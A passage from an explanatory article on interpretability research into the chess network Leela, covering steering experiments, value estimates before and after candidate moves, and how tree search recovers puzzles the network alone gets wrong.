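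Steering Leela to give less weight to threats may just make it more likely to capture and check. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a simple preference for such moves would solve many of them. For each of 31 concepts, the researchers compared how well the concept distinguishes these types of move with how well steering by it works. The correlation was moderate, at 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. Three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relation predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

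So move type explains part of the effect but probably not all of it. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the correct move had never ranked first after any layer, so the late layers had no leading solution to override. Judging by the figures, these puzzles account for nearly half of the 519 gains. Steering towards risk seems to help with puzzles in general, because the winning move is so often risky. That makes 71.7% too high as an estimate of how many solutions the network had found and then suppressed.

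Steering Leela at layer 2 toward exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the last layer. The researchers infer that the early steering works mainly by weakening the final override. This is plausible, but they calculated the steering direction from its effect on the final policy, so a late effect is partly to be expected.

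Neither experiment shows how the network implements caution. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that Stockfish's formulas are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents. There is good evidence that a general leaning towards safe moves contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence about how many failures this leaning causes by itself.

### The value estimate before and after the move

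To compare Leela's value estimate with its chosen move, the LessWrong test took the estimate from the puzzle position, before any move. Sandmann and colleagues did this too, but they also played each move on the board and took the network's estimate for the new position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

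| Puzzles | Chance of winning before the move | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Composed mates, solved | About 40% | Not measured |
| Composed mates, missed | About 30% | Not measured |
| Lichess puzzles, solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Lichess puzzles, forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |

Leela chose its move after processing the original board once. The 97.0% evaluation favouring the correct move comes from a separate run, with the sacrifice already on the board and all 15 layers available to calculate what follows. By playing the move and running the network again, the researchers in effect carried out one step of search for it. The 97.0% therefore doesn't prove that Leela had identified the correct move when it chose another.

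The queen puzzle is an extreme case. On the original board, the value estimate gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. Black's estimated chance of winning rises to 99.8% after the queen takes on f1 and falls to 0.3% after the retreat to c8. The network evaluates the position correctly after the capture, but its estimate for the original board agrees with its choice of move, and both are wrong. The researchers say of the whole set that the two evaluations don't contradict each other, because they concern different boards.

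The estimates before the move are therefore the relevant test of foresight, and in forgotten puzzles they show little sign of it. On average, Leela rates a draw as most likely, and a loss (36.3%) as more likely than a win (21.6%). The patching shows that information about the winning line affects the policy in these positions, but not enough to make the policy favor the winning move or the evaluation favor a win.

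Even that 21.6% need not reflect a glimpse of the win on the original board. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move:

value of the position = sum over moves of (probability of the move × value after the move).

In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the estimated chance of winning after it is about 75.7%. The correct move therefore contributes 0.169 × 75.7, or 12.8 percentage points, to the expected chance of winning. The other moves add 10.2 points, mostly from moves that lead to equal or slightly better positions. The total is 23.0%, close to the network's direct estimate of 21.6%. Leela's estimate is about right for a player who finds the winning move one time in six.

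The same calculation could also explain the composed puzzles. Suppose Leela ranks the only winning move first but gives it a probability of just 45%, and would rate its winning chances at 90% after playing it and near zero after any other move. Its estimate before the move should then be 0.45 × 90%, or about 40%, which is what p.b. found for solved mates. This is compatible with a network that recognises the win one move later. It doesn't suggest that the network had calculated the mate, because a player who had would choose the move with near certainty.

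For solved Lichess puzzles, the estimate before the move averages 63.0%, about 41 points above the figure for forgotten puzzles, compared with a gap of only about 10 points in the composed set. This fits Jenner's suggestion that correct first moves in the composed set were often lucky, and that correct moves in his team's kind of puzzle more often come with some recognition of the win. But the sets differ in other ways too, since the Lichess positions come from real games and the forgotten ones are only some of the puzzles that Leela fails. Running the weaker network on the composed puzzles, as Jenner proposed, would be a more direct check.

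### What search recovers

Leela normally plays with a tree search, which does evaluate the positions after each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on how many positions it could examine. They tested both the normal policy and the policy read after layer 13, leaving the value estimates unchanged.

| Positions examined | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the policy after layer 13 |
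|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Searching eight positions is enough to solve more than half of the puzzles that the network alone gets wrong. Once the search tries the correct move, the value estimate for the new position is enough for the search to choose it. The final policy needs more search because it gives the correct move a low probability, which delays that first try. On the puzzles that Leela solves without search, the final policy guides the search better only at the smallest search limits. With the policy from layer 13, the engine already solves 98.6% of these puzzles after eight positions.

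The researchers also ran the training search, with its original settings, on the forgotten puzzles to find the move probabilities Leela would have been trained to match. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy was. The training goal therefore did not reward the cautious choice in these positions, which had probably never come up in training. A preference for caution that works in ordinary games seems to have carried over to positions where it is wrong.

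The value estimate also misjudges some positions. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, the training search did not settle on the correct move, although Stockfish confirms that the move wins. In most of these, the network rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search tried the move but soon stopped exploring it.
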